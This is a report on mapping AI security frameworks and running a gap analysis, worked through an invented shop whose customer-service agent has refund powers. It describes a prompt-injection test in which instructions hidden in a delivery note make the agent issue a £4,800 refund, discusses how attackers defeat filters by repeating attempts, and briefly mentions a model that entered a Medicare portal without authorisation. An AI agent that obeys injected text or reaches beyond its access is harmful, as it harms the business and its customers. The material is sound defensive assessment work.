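The next draft could differ considerably. NIST was working through more than 1,400 comments after a workshop in January 2026. Participants asked for a machine-readable version and more examples involving agents, but also asked NIST not to make the Profile so specific that it might go out of date. NIST (2026) then scheduled an April session on the priorities and accompanying advice. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft.

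### What SP 800-218A and AI 100-2 add

SP 800-218A extends NIST's general guide to secure software development to cover generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and recommends practices for protecting them. It is therefore more relevant to SAIF's model creators than to its model consumers. A company that trains a language model could use the document to check how it protects weights and training data during development. A hospital that rents the model can't carry out most of these practices, but it can ask its supplier about them.

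NIST says a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to these practices would help developers. It would also like to map the controls to its draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. NIST describes this work as "resources pending", so it may not be available soon.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the kind of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to reduce the damage. To plan tests, an organisation can go through the attacks during the AI RMF's Map function and record those that apply to its system. A more complete record allows a more complete evaluation under MEASURE 2.7.

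Recording the attacker's knowledge also makes test results easier to interpret. The overlay outline quotes AI 100-2 on extracting training data: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". Suppose testers ask the hospital's tuned model for patients' letters and get nothing. They might extract some if they supplied the first two lines of a real letter and asked the model to continue. A former employee might know those lines, so the hospital should run both tests and report the results separately.

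The draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), has the same title but a new number, SP 2400-102, and a separate index of attacks on agents. The overlay outline uses attack codes from the 2025 edition, so a mapping that includes those codes should cite that edition.

### One SAIF control compared with the NIST documents

The table compares SAIF's Model and Data Access Controls with items from each of these documents, using a bank's fraud-detection model as the example. Each row compares an item directly with the SAIF control, because two items that both match a third may not match each other. The matches are suggestions, and neither NIST nor Google has published them.

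| Item | How it relates to the SAIF control | Evidence the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-06 | Broader, because it covers the bank's other systems as well | A list of accounts that can read or change the weights, with a reason for each |
| Overlay outline, AC-06 | More detailed, because it suggests separate identities for programs | Different accounts for the training pipeline and the service that runs the model |
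| Cyber AI Profile, PR.AA-05 | Adds a written policy and reviews | The policy and dated records of reviews |
| AI RMF, MAP 4.2 | Partial match, because the bank also has to document the control | An entry that links the weights to their access limits and an owner |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 1.3 | Partial match, because restricting access is one response to the risk of theft | A plan that names the risk and the chosen response |
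| AI RMF, MEASURE 2.7 | The control alone is not an evaluation | Results of attempts to open the weights without permission |

Most of this evidence is settings and documents. Only the last row requires the bank to test whether the restrictions work. The bank could have convincing evidence for the first five rows and still have a serious gap, such as a forgotten backup from which a tester with an ordinary employee's account could copy the weights.

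An analyst could use the sources together, starting with SAIF to identify the control, then using AC-06 and its overlay guidance to specify the accounts, and finally using the AI RMF to check that the bank has documented and tested the result. The Cyber AI Profile gives PR.AA-05 a priority of 1 under Secure, which suggests doing this work early.

### When to use ISO/IEC 42001 or the CSA matrix

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Its more specific items cover policies, roles, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relationships with suppliers and customers.

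It does not replace a catalogue of security controls. NIST's crosswalk to the standard's final draft pairs MAP 4.2, which covers controls for components, with items on technical documentation, information for users, and suppliers. None of these items would help the bank decide who should be able to read its model's weights.

An organisation might still prefer ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers ask for a certificate, or if it sells mainly in countries where an international standard carries more weight than American guidance. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the general security standard, could also add AI to its existing audits and management reviews. It would still need a source such as SAIF or SP 800-53 for technical details.

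The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is closer to a control catalogue. Its controls fall into 18 domains, including application security, data protection, identity management, model security and supply chains. The matrix also lists who is responsible for each control, such as the company that provides a model or the one that builds an application on it. Suppliers can use a companion questionnaire to describe how they meet the controls.

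This suits a company that rents most of its AI through the cloud. A company choosing between three chatbot suppliers can ask them all the same questions and compare the answers. The matrix is also available now, while NIST's overlays for chatbots and agents are not.

The main drawback of the CSA matrix is its length, since it has about ten times as many controls as SAIF. Much of it also overlaps with NIST SP 800-53, so a US government contractor that already uses that catalogue would repeat a lot of work by adopting the whole matrix. The contractor would probably do better to keep SP 800-53, add SAIF's agent controls, and consult the CSA matrix only on subjects that neither covers well.

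## Carrying out a gap analysis, with a worked example

The AI RMF recommends comparing a Current Profile with a Target Profile but provides no template. NIST's quick-start guide for its Cybersecurity Framework gives a fuller method with five steps (NIST, 2024): decide the scope, gather information, fill in both profiles, analyse the gaps and plan the work, then carry out the plan and update the profiles. The method transfers easily to the AI RMF because both frameworks consist of outcomes. Another NIST guide, SP 800-53A, is a better source for checking whether a control works.

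The example is an invented online shop that sells household goods. Its customer-service agent runs on a language model rented from a supplier. The agent chats with logged-in customers, looks up their orders in the shop's database and issues refunds through a payment tool. It issues about 600 refunds a month, averaging £45 each. The shop asks an analyst who didn't build the agent to compare its controls with SAIF and the AI RMF. The table splits NIST's five steps into eight.

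| Step | Who does it | Document that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the scope and list AI assets | Analyst, with IT, purchasing and support staff | Scope statement and asset list |
| 2. Fix the organisation's role | Analyst and whoever manages the supplier's contract | A sheet dividing each control between shop and supplier |
| 3. Choose the target items | Customer-service manager, who owns the agent, and finance manager | Target Profile |
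| 4. Collect evidence | Analyst and testers | Assessment plan and evidence log |
| 5. Rate design and operation | Analyst, with a second person checking | Current Profile |
| 6. Rank the gaps by risk | Analyst and both managers | Ranked list of gaps |
| 7. Assign owners and dates | Managing director | Action plan |
| 8. Repeat after changes | Customer-service manager | Updated profiles |

### Setting the scope and finding all the AI

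NIST recommends that, before filling in a profile, an organisation decide why it wants one, which systems, suppliers and threats the profile will cover, and who will set expectations for the work. An organisation can have several profiles with different scopes. The shop's scope statement covers the agent, everything the agent can read or change, and any other AI tool that handles customers' orders or messages. It also states that a separate review will cover the fairness of refund decisions, so that nobody later assumes the analyst checked whether those decisions are fair.

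The analyst groups the assets under environment, platform, model and data. These four headings come from *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the US non-profit MITRE to securing systems that contain AI. *SAFE-AI* uses "data" only for what developers train and tune a model on. The shop has no such data, but its agent reads help articles, order records and the delivery notes that customers type at checkout. Any of these could contain hidden instructions, so the analyst lists them too.

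The IT department's list contains only the agent. The analyst finds two more tools by checking expense claims and sign-in records and by talking to support staff. Staff paste long complaints into a free chatbot to get summaries, and a recent update to the helpdesk software switched on a feature that drafts replies. Missing unregistered tools like these is a common error, because a free tool needs no purchase order and an update needs no new contract. Asking staff what they do when a complaint is three pages long is more likely to uncover the chatbot than asking which AI systems they use, which tends to produce the official answer.

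Tools like ChatGPT can expose confidential data. Google gives the example of Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after discovering that private source code had leaked through prompts.

### Fixing the role and dividing the controls

The shop doesn't train or store models, so it is a model consumer and has 17 of SAIF's 24 controls to consider. On Google's *Secure AI Framework* page, the top half of the risk map is most relevant to consumers, and the bottom half is for creators. The analyst confirms with the agent's developer that nobody has tuned the model on old chats, because tuning would make the shop a creator too.

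The role shows which controls are relevant but not who carries out each part. Kressel and colleagues describe the controls on AI services as typically "hybrid", meaning that the supplier and the customer each do part of the work. With input filtering, for example, the supplier runs the filter, but the shop decides which text passes through it.

Because of that division, taking the supplier's word is a mistake even when the supplier is honest. The supplier tells the shop that its filter stops 99% of prompt injections, and that may well be accurate for the supplier's own tests. But the shop sends only chat messages through the filter, while the agent reads delivery notes straight from the database. If an attacker put instructions in a delivery note, the filter would never check them.

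SANS, a security training organisation, has a self-assessment that gives 0 or 1 out of 5 to organisations that accept suppliers' claims about AI at face value. To score 3, an organisation has to require evidence such as adversarial test results before it buys. The shop's analyst asks the supplier which attacks it tried, on which version of the model and with which settings, then repeats some of the tests on the shop's own agent. The shop can't test everything this way. For instance, it can't check who at the supplier can read its chats, so it has to rely on the contract and an independent audit report. The analyst marks such evidence as coming from the supplier.

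### Google's self-assessments and CoSAI's replacement

A questionnaire can help the shop decide where to look first. *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented Google's questionnaire, the *Risk Self Assessment*, as a way to turn SAIF into "an actionable checklist". The questionnaire has 13 questions. The first is about how the organisation uses generative AI. Four are about managing data, and four more cover inventories, access, tampering and vulnerable software. The last four are about large-scale malicious queries, secure coding, adversarial testing and agents.

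The resulting report divides SAIF's 15 risks into those relevant to the organisation and those the organisation has mitigated. For each risk, it gives a short definition, suggested controls and the related questions. Google doesn't collect the answers.

The questionnaire is reasonable for starting a discussion, as Google recommends, but it could not reveal the shop's worst problem. Its only question about agents, which is also the only one linked to rogue actions, is whether the organisation builds or deploys any that can act for users. The shop would answer yes whether its agent could refund £20 or £20,000. The question on adversarial testing and training is also awkward, because a shop that rents its model can usually do only the testing.

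Google's separate questionnaire for agents comes closer. Its seven questions cover the agent's identity and access, its records, user control, the model's built-in safety, guardrails in the tools, screening of input and output, and testing. The guardrails are product-specific limits on what an agent's tools can do, such as a cap on refunds. But the shop's payment tool already blocks a second refund on the same order, so an employee could truthfully say that the agent has guardrails, even though it can refund any amount the first time.

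The Risk Map Explorer replaced CoSAI's own questionnaire, which was written for two roles and so no longer fits the map's longer list of roles. The explorer gives no scores, which is sensible because any score would depend on unchecked answers. The shop would probably look under "application developer" and get a list of controls to investigate, without any indication that it had already mitigated the risks.

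The explorer covers only the start of the work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Operationalizing the CoSAI Risk Map* introduces a four-phase approach by Omar Santos, who co-chairs the coalition's governing board. The approach begins with a role-based risk assessment and extends to building security into software development.

### Choosing the target items

NIST calls prioritisation the defining feature of a profile. In its template, each outcome has columns for current practices, their status and a rating, followed by the priority and the goals. Organisations can add or remove columns, and they can adapt a published profile for their sector or technology instead of writing one from scratch. The shop uses the Generative AI Profile for ideas and picks ten items for its first round.

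The analyst writes one row for each statement that testers can check, instead of one for each control. Agent Permissions therefore gets two rows, one for reading orders and one for issuing refunds. In a single row, a good rating for protecting the order database could offset a poor rating for protecting the shop's money.

Sometimes the analyst has to combine items instead. Agent Observability and MEASURE 2.4 both call for monitoring what the agent does, and the shop would show the same logs as evidence for each. Putting both in one row keeps the logs from counting twice in the score.

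The finance manager sets the target for refunds before any testing:

- The payment tool never refunds more than the customer paid.
- A member of staff approves any refund above £100.
- The agent's refunds total no more than £2,000 a day.

The agent normally refunds about £900 a day, so the daily limit leaves room for a busy week. The second rule names staff because SAIF's Agent User Control relies on the user's approval. This agent's user is the customer, and a customer who asks for an undeserved refund will approve it.

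### Collecting evidence by three methods

NIST (2022) released the current revision of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, to help organisations verify that their controls are in place and achieve the desired results. Assessors use three methods (examine, interview and test), which they apply to documents, technical safeguards, activities such as making backups, and the people who carry out those activities. A test compares actual behaviour with expected behaviour under specified conditions, according to the copy of NIST's wording on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers.

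The three methods give three different pictures of the shop's refunds:

1. **Examine.** The refund policy states that nobody may refund more than £100 without a manager's approval. The analyst then opens the payment tool's settings and finds that the agent's account has no limit.
2. **Interview.** The developer explains that the model's instructions tell it never to refund more than the price of the order.
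3. **Test.** In a copy of the system connected to a dummy payment account, a tester places a £48 order and hides a request in the delivery note. When the tester asks the agent where the parcel is, the agent reads the note and refunds £4,800.

An analyst who had read only the policy would have mistaken it for a control and recorded a £100 limit. The policy binds employees, but no software applies it to the agent. The test shows that the instruction to the model isn't a dependable limit either. The analyst also compares the copy's settings with those of the live system. If the live payment tool had a limit that the copy lacked, the test would have shown a gap that the live system didn't have.

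Effort can vary from row to row. SP 800-53A describes it with two attributes, depth (how rigorous the work is) and coverage (how much of the system it includes). NIST's (2024) guide to assessing government contractors lets the customer define both. The shop's analyst samples 40 cancelled orders to see whether customers confirmed them, but spends two days on refunds, where a weakness would cost far more.

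NIST SP 800-53A provides procedures that the analyst can use as a starting point for the organisation's assessment plan. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that AI may affect, and supply interview questions for them. Their guide follows the process used in US federal agencies, in which assessors write a plan, a report of their findings, and then a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing the problems. A small organisation can keep all three in one spreadsheet.

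The evidence log lists each item's number, date, source and the rows it supports, which makes another form of double counting visible. The security manager submits a report by outside testers as evidence for three rows: access to the application, access to orders, and red teaming. The testers checked the shop's login page and its limit on messages but never sent the agent a message, so their report supports only the first row. The same evidence can support several rows if it contains a separate result for each. The log should still show which rows share a source, because a mistake in that source could undermine them all.

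### Rating design and operation separately

When NIST announced a draft of SP 800-53A, it wrote that assessors should find out whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. It added that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork. The shop simplifies these criteria to two ratings. The design rating covers whether the control would meet the target if all people and systems followed the plan. The operation rating covers whether records and tests show that they are following it. Each rating can be 0 (no), 0.5 (partly) or 1 (fully), and the row's score is the lower of the two.

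SP 800-53A has no middle rating. As The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements* summarises it, assessors judge each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". That works well for narrow statements, but the shop's rows are broader, so a middle rating is used to distinguish a patchy control from a missing one. Two analysts may disagree about what counts as "partly".

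| Row | SAIF control | AI RMF | Evidence found | Design | Operation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Permissions (orders) | MAP 4.2 | A documented rule limits customers to their own orders, and 300 attempts to see others' failed | 1 | 1 | Retest after changes |
| 2 | Agent Permissions (refunds) | MANAGE 1.3 | The payment tool accepts any amount, and a £4,800 refund on a £48 order went through | 0 | 0 | Put the limits in the payment tool |
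| 3 | Agent User Control | MAP 3.5 (human oversight) | A documented rule requires customers to confirm cancellations, and all 40 sampled had done so | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | Agent Observability | MEASURE 2.4 | Logs show every action, but staff did only five of the last 12 weekly reviews | 1 | 0.5 | Reserve time for reviews |
| 5 | Input Validation and Sanitization | MANAGE 1.3 | The filter stopped 50 test attacks in chats but doesn't scan delivery notes | 0.5 | 1 | Send delivery notes through the filter |
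| 6 | Red Teaming | MEASURE 2.7 | Staff attacked the agent before all four releases this year but never sought a refund | 0.5 | 1 | Add refunds to the test plan |
| 7 | Application Access Management | MANAGE 1.3 | Outside testers confirmed the login and the limit of 30 messages an hour | 1 | 1 | None |
| 8 | User Data Management | MEASURE 2.10 | A privacy assessment calls for deleting chats after 90 days, and the oldest was 88 days old | 1 | 1 | None |
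| 9 | None for this role | GOVERN 1.6 | Purchasing lists every AI product it buys, but free tools and updates escape the list | 0.5 | 1 | Add the two tools and survey staff twice a year |
| 10 | None | MANAGE 2.4 | In a drill, staff switched the agent off in four minutes, within the limit of ten | 1 | 1 | Repeat the drill twice a year |

Rows 4 and 6 have the same score for opposite reasons. The weekly reviews are well planned, but staff do them less than half the time, so the manager has to free up hours for them. The red team follows its plan every time, but the plan omits refunds, so someone has to rewrite it. Refund fraud was missing from the plan because nobody had listed it as a risk under the Map function.

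Published scales don't always prevent generous ratings. NIST's sample row describes an organisation that has a policy on configuring its computers, but its staff don't follow the policy consistently and unauthorised changes may go unnoticed. NIST gives the row 3 out of 5 without explaining what a 3 means. SANS is stricter in one respect, because it caps undocumented claims at stage 2. But it accepts a policy as documentation, so the cap wouldn't catch a policy that nobody follows. The shop's analyst counts a control as operating only if a record, a setting or a test result shows that it is.

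### Calculating the scores

The plain score is the average of the ten rows. The scores add up to 7, so the result is 70%.

For the weighted score, the analyst and the managers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm if the control were missing, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the two to get the row's weight. The calculation is the same as for an organisation's result, except that it omits match strength because the analyst has compared the evidence with the target directly.

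| Row | Likelihood × impact | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to orders | 3 × 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2. Refunds | 5 × 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Customer confirmation | 2 × 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4. Log reviews | 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5. Input filter | 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 6. Red teaming | 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 7. Login and message limits | 3 × 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8. Deletion of chats | 2 × 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
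| 9. Inventory | 4 × 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10. Switching off | 3 × 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **7** | **56** |

The weighted score is 56 ÷ 100, or 56%. The difference between the two scores matters most when the shop decides what to do next. Suppose it can either close the four partial gaps or fix the refunds:

| | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 70% | 56% |
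| After closing the four partial gaps | 90% | 75% |
| After fixing only the refunds | 80% | 81% |

A manager who wanted the highest plain score would close the four partial gaps and report 90%, but the agent could still refund any amount. A fraudster who placed 20 orders of £48 each would spend £960 and could receive £96,000.

Fixing the refunds raises the weighted score only slightly more than closing the partial gaps, and this result depends on two of the managers' estimates. If they had rated refunds at the same shop 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the weight would be 16 instead of 25. Closing the partial gaps would then raise the weighted score to 82%, while fixing the refunds would raise it to only 79%.

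The weights also don't reflect how one gap can worsen another. Missed log reviews, for example, make unlimited refunds worse because a theft could continue for weeks before anyone noticed. For these reasons, the analyst describes the refund gap in words above the scores: "Anyone with an account can take any sum from the shop." As a rule, the report also omits the overall percentage while any row with a weight of 20 or more scores 0.

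The errors described earlier would have distorted the result far more than the choice of weights. If an analyst had accepted the refund and log-review policies as proof, believed the supplier about its filter, counted the outside testers' report as red teaming and used the IT department's list without checking it, every row would have scored 1 and the shop would have received 100%.

A Cloud Security Alliance method sorts whole AI systems into low, medium and high risk by their possible consequences, then matches controls to each level. This can help a company with 30 AI systems decide which to assess first. It wouldn't help the shop decide whether to prioritize its refund limits or its inventory, since both belong to the same assessment.

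### Assigning owners and dates

The analyst ranks the gaps by how much weight each one loses: 25 for the refunds, 6 for the input filter, 4.5 each for log reviews and red teaming, and 4 for the inventory. NIST says the action plan then needs an action, a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources for each gap. The actions are already in the table of ratings. The shop adds a column for the evidence that will show the gap has closed, because otherwise an owner could mark an item as done after writing another policy.

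| Gap, in order of priority | Owner | Deadline | Resources | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Finance manager | Two weeks | Five days of a developer's time | Test refunds above each limit fail |
| Input filter | Agent's developer | One month | Three days, plus a higher filter bill | The filter stops 50 attacks in delivery notes |
| Log reviews | Customer-service manager | Ten weeks | Two hours a week | Records of eight reviews in a row |
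| Red teaming | Security manager | Next release | One extra day per release | Results of attempts to obtain refunds |
| Inventory | IT manager | One month | Two days | Entries for both tools, with a decision to approve or block each |

Two weeks is too long to leave the refunds unlimited. The managing director removes the agent's access to the payment tool the same day, and the agent passes refund requests to staff instead. Handling about 20 refunds a day at five minutes each takes staff an hour and 40 minutes a day, which the shop can manage for two weeks.

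The new limits will reduce the possible loss but not eliminate it. If a fraudster found a way to get refunds within the rules, the daily limit would still allow losses of up to £14,000 in the seven days between log reviews. The £100 threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the fraudster could ask for many smaller refunds. If staff skipped a review, the possible loss would double to £28,000. The finance manager has to decide whether the shop can accept that risk or also needs a daily alert, and record the decision.

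### Repeating the analysis after changes

NIST treats profiles as part of a continuing cycle, in which organizations update them as risks change. It suggests tracking two kinds of indicator between assessments. A performance indicator, such as the share of weekly reviews that staff complete, shows whether a control is running. A risk indicator, such as the number of refunds that the payment tool blocks each day, shows whether the risk is growing.

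The shop repeats the whole analysis once a year and the affected rows whenever something important changes. If the supplier replaces the model, testers repeat the attacks in rows 5 and 6, because the new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. Row 1 needs only a short check, since the database enforces that limit whichever model the agent uses. If the shop adds a new source of text, such as customer reviews, it checks whether that text passes through the filter.

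New powers need the most attention. Suppose that six months later the shop lets the agent send replacements for damaged goods. The refund limits would still be in place, and row 2 would still score 1. But the payment tool doesn't handle replacements, so a fraudster who could no longer get £4,800 in cash might order a £5 mug, report it broken and persuade the agent to send a £600 coffee machine. The analyst would need to add a row for replacements, with its own limits and tests, before the shop turned the feature on.

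## What a completed mapping proves

A completed mapping shows how the items in two documents correspond, but it doesn't show that any organisation has carried them out. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, maps the AI RMF to a set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. All 72 subcategories have a match, 47 direct and 25 partial. Saxton discloses that AI helped draft the mapping on 9 November 2026 and that its author reviewed it the next day. The review may have been thorough, since checking 72 rows at five minutes each takes six hours. But a bank could adopt all of these controls on paper, cite the complete mapping, and still let any employee copy its fraud-detection model.

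People can take a mapping as support for four different claims. The table shows the evidence each claim needs, using as an example the online shop's rule that a member of staff must approve any refund above £100.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The control is required | A law, a contract or a target the organisation has adopted | The finance manager's written target |
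| The control exists | Settings, code or a named person with the task | The £100 limit in the live payment tool |
| The control operates | Tests, and records over a period | Test refunds of £101 wait for approval, and six months of logs show no exceptions |
| The control lowers risk | A comparison of harm, or of successful attacks, with and without it | Testers obtain far less money with the limit on than with it off |

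A mapping helps only with the first row, and only partly, because matching a control to a voluntary framework shows that the control is recommended, not that it is required. A gap analysis can show that controls exist and operate, but an organisation still has to measure whether they lower risk.

### Measuring whether a safeguard lowers risk

The refund limit is easy to assess. If the payment tool never refunds more than the customer paid, a £48 order can't produce a £4,800 refund, whatever anyone writes to the agent. A filter against prompt injection is harder to assess because it has to classify text, and an attacker whose message fails can reword it and try again.

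Suppose a filter and the model behind it together stop 97% of attempted attacks. An attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding with one attempt, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A supplier could therefore advertise a 97% block rate for the same system that a red team reports it can nearly always get through when allowed 100 attempts.

This makes published results easy to misread. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who worked on the agency's classification of attacks, cites a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents, reported by Zou and colleagues in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (2025). In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he summarises the result as a "near perfect rate of success" for prompt-based attacks, but doesn't state how many attempts an attacker needed. The agents are also older than those available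 in late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attack on a current agent would work. It is still a reason not to rely on a short test with a fixed list of attacks, because competitors adapt to what they see, as real attackers do.

A useful test report gives the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the testers could change their approach during the test. It should also give the share of ordinary messages that the filter blocked by mistake, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the chatbot unusable.

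Testers can measure how much a filter helps against a set of attacks by running them on a copy of the system with the filter on and off. Real incidents would be better evidence about real attackers, but most organisations have too few of them. Suppose the hospital recorded four prompt injection incidents in the year before it installed a filter and two in the year after. If the filter did nothing and each of the six incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, there would still be a 34% chance of a split at least that favourable.

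### NIST's argument against fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev, published in IEEE Security & Privacy. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST believes this supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. An organisation that installed a filter in January and ticked the matching row of its mapping would therefore have no reason to consider the work finished.

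The proof assumes that an organisation has a policy dividing prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, that its safeguards are computations, and that attackers act through the prompt. Vassilev models the safeguards as a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. At first, the proof also assumes that prompts can be any length and that the system has unlimited computing power.

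Vassilev then adapts a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin, which is itself a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text to an existing one.
2. Choose a large number, n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
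3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt.
4. That search program would be short. It has a fixed part plus the number n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is one million, that is 20 bits.
5. The search program would then be a program of fewer than n bits that outputs the prompt, which contradicts the statement the checker had verified. So the checker can't verify any such statement, even though infinitely many are true.

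Vassilev extends the argument to real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, but there are still far too many to test. Even if a prompt must be exactly 100 characters long and use only lower-case letters and spaces, there are 27^100, or about 10^143, possibilities.

The proof establishes less than NIST's summary suggests. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the proof doesn't connect that length to harmfulness.

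Suppose the hospital replaced free text with 20 approved questions and blocked every other prompt. Vassilev's theorem would still apply, because the checker couldn't verify some true statements about the blocked prompts. But none of those prompts would get through, so the theorem can't imply that every fixed set of safeguards has a prompt that defeats it.

The conclusion is much more plausible for systems that accept free text, but for a different reason, which Vassilev also gives. Language is ambiguous, so a historian and a criminal can ask the same question, and a filter often can't distinguish them by the words alone. The growing list of successful attacks supports the conclusion better than the theorem does.

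Filters can still be useful despite this result. It doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed or estimate how long finding one would take, and, as Vassilev points out, it doesn't give attackers a method for finding one. If better filtering cut the chance of success from 3% to 0.1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 95%. Rules enforced outside the model, such as the shop's refund limits, also apply after a prompt gets past the filters.

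Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to have red teams search constantly for new attacks, make regular updates to block what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also links types of safeguard to the AI RMF's functions, for example input filters to Map and Manage, and approval steps to Govern and Manage. The links don't go down to subcategories, so they are too coarse for a gap analysis, but they suggest that a row about a filter should record when the filter was last updated as well as whether it is on.

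### What keeps the evidence current

Red teaming, monitoring and incident records each show something the others miss. Red teaming can reveal a weakness before an attacker uses it. Monitoring shows whether controls keep operating between tests and whether attackers are changing their methods. Incident records show what caused actual harm, but only for incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI took roughly eight weeks to notice that its model had entered the Medicare portal, so a record compiled in July would have left the breach out.

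A change to the model is the most obvious reason to repeat tests, so evidence should record the exact model version and settings. A customer that rents a model can ask the supplier to keep it on the same version until the customer has tested the next one. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the customer doesn't know which of its test results still apply.

Evidence also goes out of date when the system stays the same, because attackers learn. Testers can detect this by running a fixed set of attacks on every release, which makes versions comparable, and a newly written set every three months or so. If 1% of the fixed attacks work but 15% of the new ones do, the developers have probably tuned the defences to the old test. A mapping that gives only the 1% would, for years, make the defences look stronger than they are.

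Organisations may find it hard to keep up with advances in AI. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up NIST's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company. Shared tools would at least let customers compare suppliers' results, which is difficult when each supplier designs its own tests. But developers could tune their models to the shared tests, so customers would still need some tests of their own.

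### What a customer can learn about a supplier

Suppliers sometimes advertise that a product "aligns with" the AI RMF or SAIF. Neither NIST nor Google certifies products or organisations under these frameworks, so the supplier is vouching for itself. The phrase can mean that outside testers attacked the product for a month, or that an employee filled in a spreadsheet in an afternoon. A customer can't tell from the phrase which of these happened, or whether the supplier's security is good.

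The claim is more useful if the supplier makes it specific enough to be proved false. For example, the supplier could write, "In September 2026 an outside firm tested version 4.1 of our booking chatbot against MEASURE 2.7 of AI RMF 1.0. It made 2,000 attempts to read other patients' appointments, and three succeeded. We fixed the cause, and none of the 2,000 attempts in a retest succeeded." The supplier admits a failure here, but a hospital learns far more than it would from the word "aligned". The hospital can ask for the report, check that it is buying the same version, and judge whether the attempts resemble the attacks it fears.

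Unsupported claims about safety can also have legal consequences. On 23 October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices laws, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards are failing to protect consumers (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The reported allegations concern safety, not any framework, but a supplier that advertises framework alignment it can't document runs a similar risk.

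Customers that want an outside opinion can look for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. Independent certification bodies audit organisations against the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme also offers certification, but it has a level at which suppliers assess themselves, so customers should check which level a supplier has reached.

A certificate shows that an auditor found the required policies and processes and saw samples of them in use. That supports the claims that controls exist and, to some extent, that they operate. The hospital can't learn from it how many attacks get past a particular chatbot. The certificate's stated scope also matters, because the supplier may be selling a different product from the one that was audited.

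### The legal defence in Texas

Texas has made following a NIST document part of a legal defence. Chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company that breaks its rules on AI can avoid liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including red teaming
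- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework.

Under the statute, substantial compliance with a recognised framework is a defence only for a company whose internal review found the violation. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the defence more broadly, listing substantial compliance with the AI RMF as a defence in its own right. The statute names the Generative AI Profile, not the AI RMF itself, although the AI RMF would very probably qualify as another recognised framework. SAIF is less certain to qualify because it covers only security. A company whose red team finds the violation doesn't need to comply with a framework to use the defence.

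The defence has little to do with security. The chapter prohibits conduct such as deliberately encouraging self-harm or crime, intentional unlawful discrimination, and certain sexual content. A chatbot that leaks appointments doesn't break these rules merely by being insecure. If the state accused a lender of building a model to discriminate, evidence about prompt filters would be mostly irrelevant. The lender would do better to produce its fairness tests and the review in which it discovered the problem.

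Only the state's attorney general can sue under the chapter. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring after launch. An organisation that has done a gap analysis should have most of this already. To use the internal review defence, it would also need:

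- a dated record showing that its own review found the violation
- the version of the Profile that was current at the time
- evidence of the actions it carried out, and its reasons for leaving out others.

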